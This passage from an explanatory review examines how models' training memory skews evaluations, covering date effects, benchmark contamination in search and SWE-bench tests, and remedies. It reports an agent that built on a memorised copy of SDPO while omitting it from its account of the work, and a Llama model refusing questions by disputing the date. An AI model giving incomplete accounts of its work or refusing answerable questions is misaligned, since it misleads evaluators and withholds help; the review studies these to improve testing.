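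The date in the system prompt can also lower a model's test scores. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes a search for the most harmful dates. For Llama 3.1 8B, the worst ones, in the years 1342 and 3846, lowered scores by 28.1 points on one test and 36.5 on another. A smaller Llama model lost points mostly by refusing to answer, often because it disputed the date. Four other model families did not refuse in this way. Even for Llama, the large drops depended on particular dates, since 14 July lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by no more than 5.2 points in any year from 1 to 9999.

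Models also have outdated beliefs about themselves. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026) reports quick experiments in which the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, knew their family but not their version. Recent models underestimated their own abilities. Their estimates changed little when they could search the web and test themselves, and most of the change came from finding their cutoff and inferring that they must be a later model. Variengien suspects that descriptions of older models in the pretraining text shape these beliefs more than anything the models have done themselves.

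### Tests whose answers are already in the weights

Training memory also distorts tests of what agents can do. A test of search skill is supposed to contain questions that an agent can answer only by searching, but a large model may be able to answer them from memory.

Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, measured how often this happens. They were comparing search agents on five sets of questions, most of which need several facts, and first removed 256 of the 4,125 questions because their main agent answered them without searching. Of these, 182 came from PopQA, a set of single-fact questions. They then put the remaining 3,869 to two models that had no access to search. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the listed one, along with the scores of agents that could search:

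| Model | No search | One agent that searches | A main agent that sends out search agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 36.65 | 37.24 | 41.77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.58 | 31.38 | 36.86 |

If the DeepSeek figures all come from the same model, search alone raised its score by 0.6 points, compared with 12.8 for Qwen. Removing the questions that the main agent had answered directly was not enough to exclude those it could answer from memory, because an agent that knows an answer may search anyway. Exact matching probably hides some of the benefit of search, since DeepSeek gained 2.9 points on a score that gives credit for partly matching words.

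Cai and colleagues treat DeepSeek's score without search as a sign of contamination, meaning that the test questions were in its training data. That is possible, but the questions are about facts in Wikipedia, which a model could know without having seen the test. Both explanations have the same effect on the measurement.

They therefore had Qwen3-32B write the final answer in every system with separate search agents, which doesn't fully remove the influence of training memory. Their main finding is that the size of the model that splits up the question matters much more than the size of the models that search, and they attribute this to larger models splitting questions better. But a main agent with the answer stored in its weights can also write more specific questions. Their prompt instructed the main agent not to add guesses to its searches, which reduces this effect without ruling it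 out.

### Coding agents that remember the fix

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in public Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and solves the task if its change passes hidden tests. Since the projects and their fixes are public, the models' pretraining data may include the solutions.

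OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models could recall the benchmark's tasks from training. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the published fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash by trying different prompts. All three reproduced the published fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the correct new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

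GPT-5 had the fixes and could have leaked them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The method shows that some solutions are in the weights, but the company doesn't say how many. Also, a model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning may not use it during normal work.

There is some evidence that models use their training memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option named "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this option had probably appeared around version 4.1 of Django, a toolkit for building websites, and added it. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes, as any experienced programmer might, so it is hard to say whether this was cheating or expertise. Either way, a model that reasoned equally well without that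 memory would have failed.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The same check found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken for other reasons.

### A research task that expired

A new test can lose its value within months. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which came from a recent paper. The first two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

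Before the write-up was finished, newer models came out whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method built on a partial copy of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but did not mention the technique in its account of the work. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation, though the agent would have seemed inventive to anyone who saw only the score and that account.

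No model matched the original result, including those that remembered the technique. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments.

### Deciding when to search

An agent that searched for everything would be slow and expensive, so it has to judge when its memory is good enough. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a search costs $c$ points and leads to the right answer with probability $r$, and memory is right with probability $p$. Then the agent should search when

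$$r-p>c, \qquad p=k\,u$$

Here $k$ is the chance that the model correctly recalls what its training text said, and $u$ is the chance that this is still true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $k=0.98$ and $u=0.7$, that searching gives the right answer with probability $r=0.9$, and that the penalty for searching is $c=0.05$. Memory is then right only 69% of the time. Searching raises the chance of a right answer by 0.21, which outweighs the penalty. An agent that considers only how well it remembers would compare 0.9 with 0.98 and not search.

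Existing methods mostly deal with $k$. *Knowledge-driven Reasoning for Mobile Agentic AI* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Self-RAG trains a model to decide when to retrieve documents and to criticise what it finds. The other method retrieves documents when the model's internal confidence is low, which improved both accuracy and efficiency. But a model can be completely confident of a fact that changed last month. Estimating $u$ requires knowing which kinds of fact change, such as who holds an office, and how much time has passed since training, so a wrong idea of the date makes the estimate worse.

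When a model searches, poorly matched documents can lead it to a confident wrong answer. In the conflict experiments, a fluent false passage also made every model more likely to repeat its false claim.

### Evidence, edits and fresh tests

Requiring evidence is a partial remedy. Cai and colleagues told their search agents not to answer from memory and to return one to three short pieces of evidence from the documents with each answer. A reader can then check whether the evidence supports the answer, but not whether the answer came from it, because a model can remember an answer first and then find a passage that agrees. This doesn't harm a user who wants a correct answer, but it inflates a score meant to measure search. Requiring evidence also doesn't help when the passage is as outdated as the model's memory.

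Mainen's remedy is to have a language model build the index, which requires understanding the content, and an ordinary program do the lookup. This suits stores with exact keys but is less useful when the agent has to work out what to look for.

Some researchers address outdated software knowledge by changing the weights. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to avoid a deprecated function and use its replacement at the same time, because suppressing only the old call often leaves the model without the right new one. The method reduced the use of deprecated functions and increased the use of correct replacements. But the model needs retraining as libraries change, and edits to a fact often fail to carry over to other ways of asking about it, as also happened in the experiments on the current year.

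Tests can avoid training memory by using material that no model has seen. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tests whether models follow documentation for software changes released after December 2023, which most widely used models at the time could not have learned in pretraining. Models with a 2025 cutoff could have learned these changes, so a test like this needs new material for each generation of models. Invented content, like Mainen's random strings, also works for later models as long as it stays private or the tester generates it afresh. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately, though these are expensive.

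The easiest safeguard is to run every test of search a second time with search switched off and report both scores. Researchers who tested DeepMind's Gopher on common sense recommended a similar comparison, between its scores with and without the question. The difference shows what search added, which is not quite the same as how well the agent searches, because an agent gets no credit for finding an answer it could have given from memory. The DeepSeek agent working alone scored 37, and the difference would have been 0.6 points.
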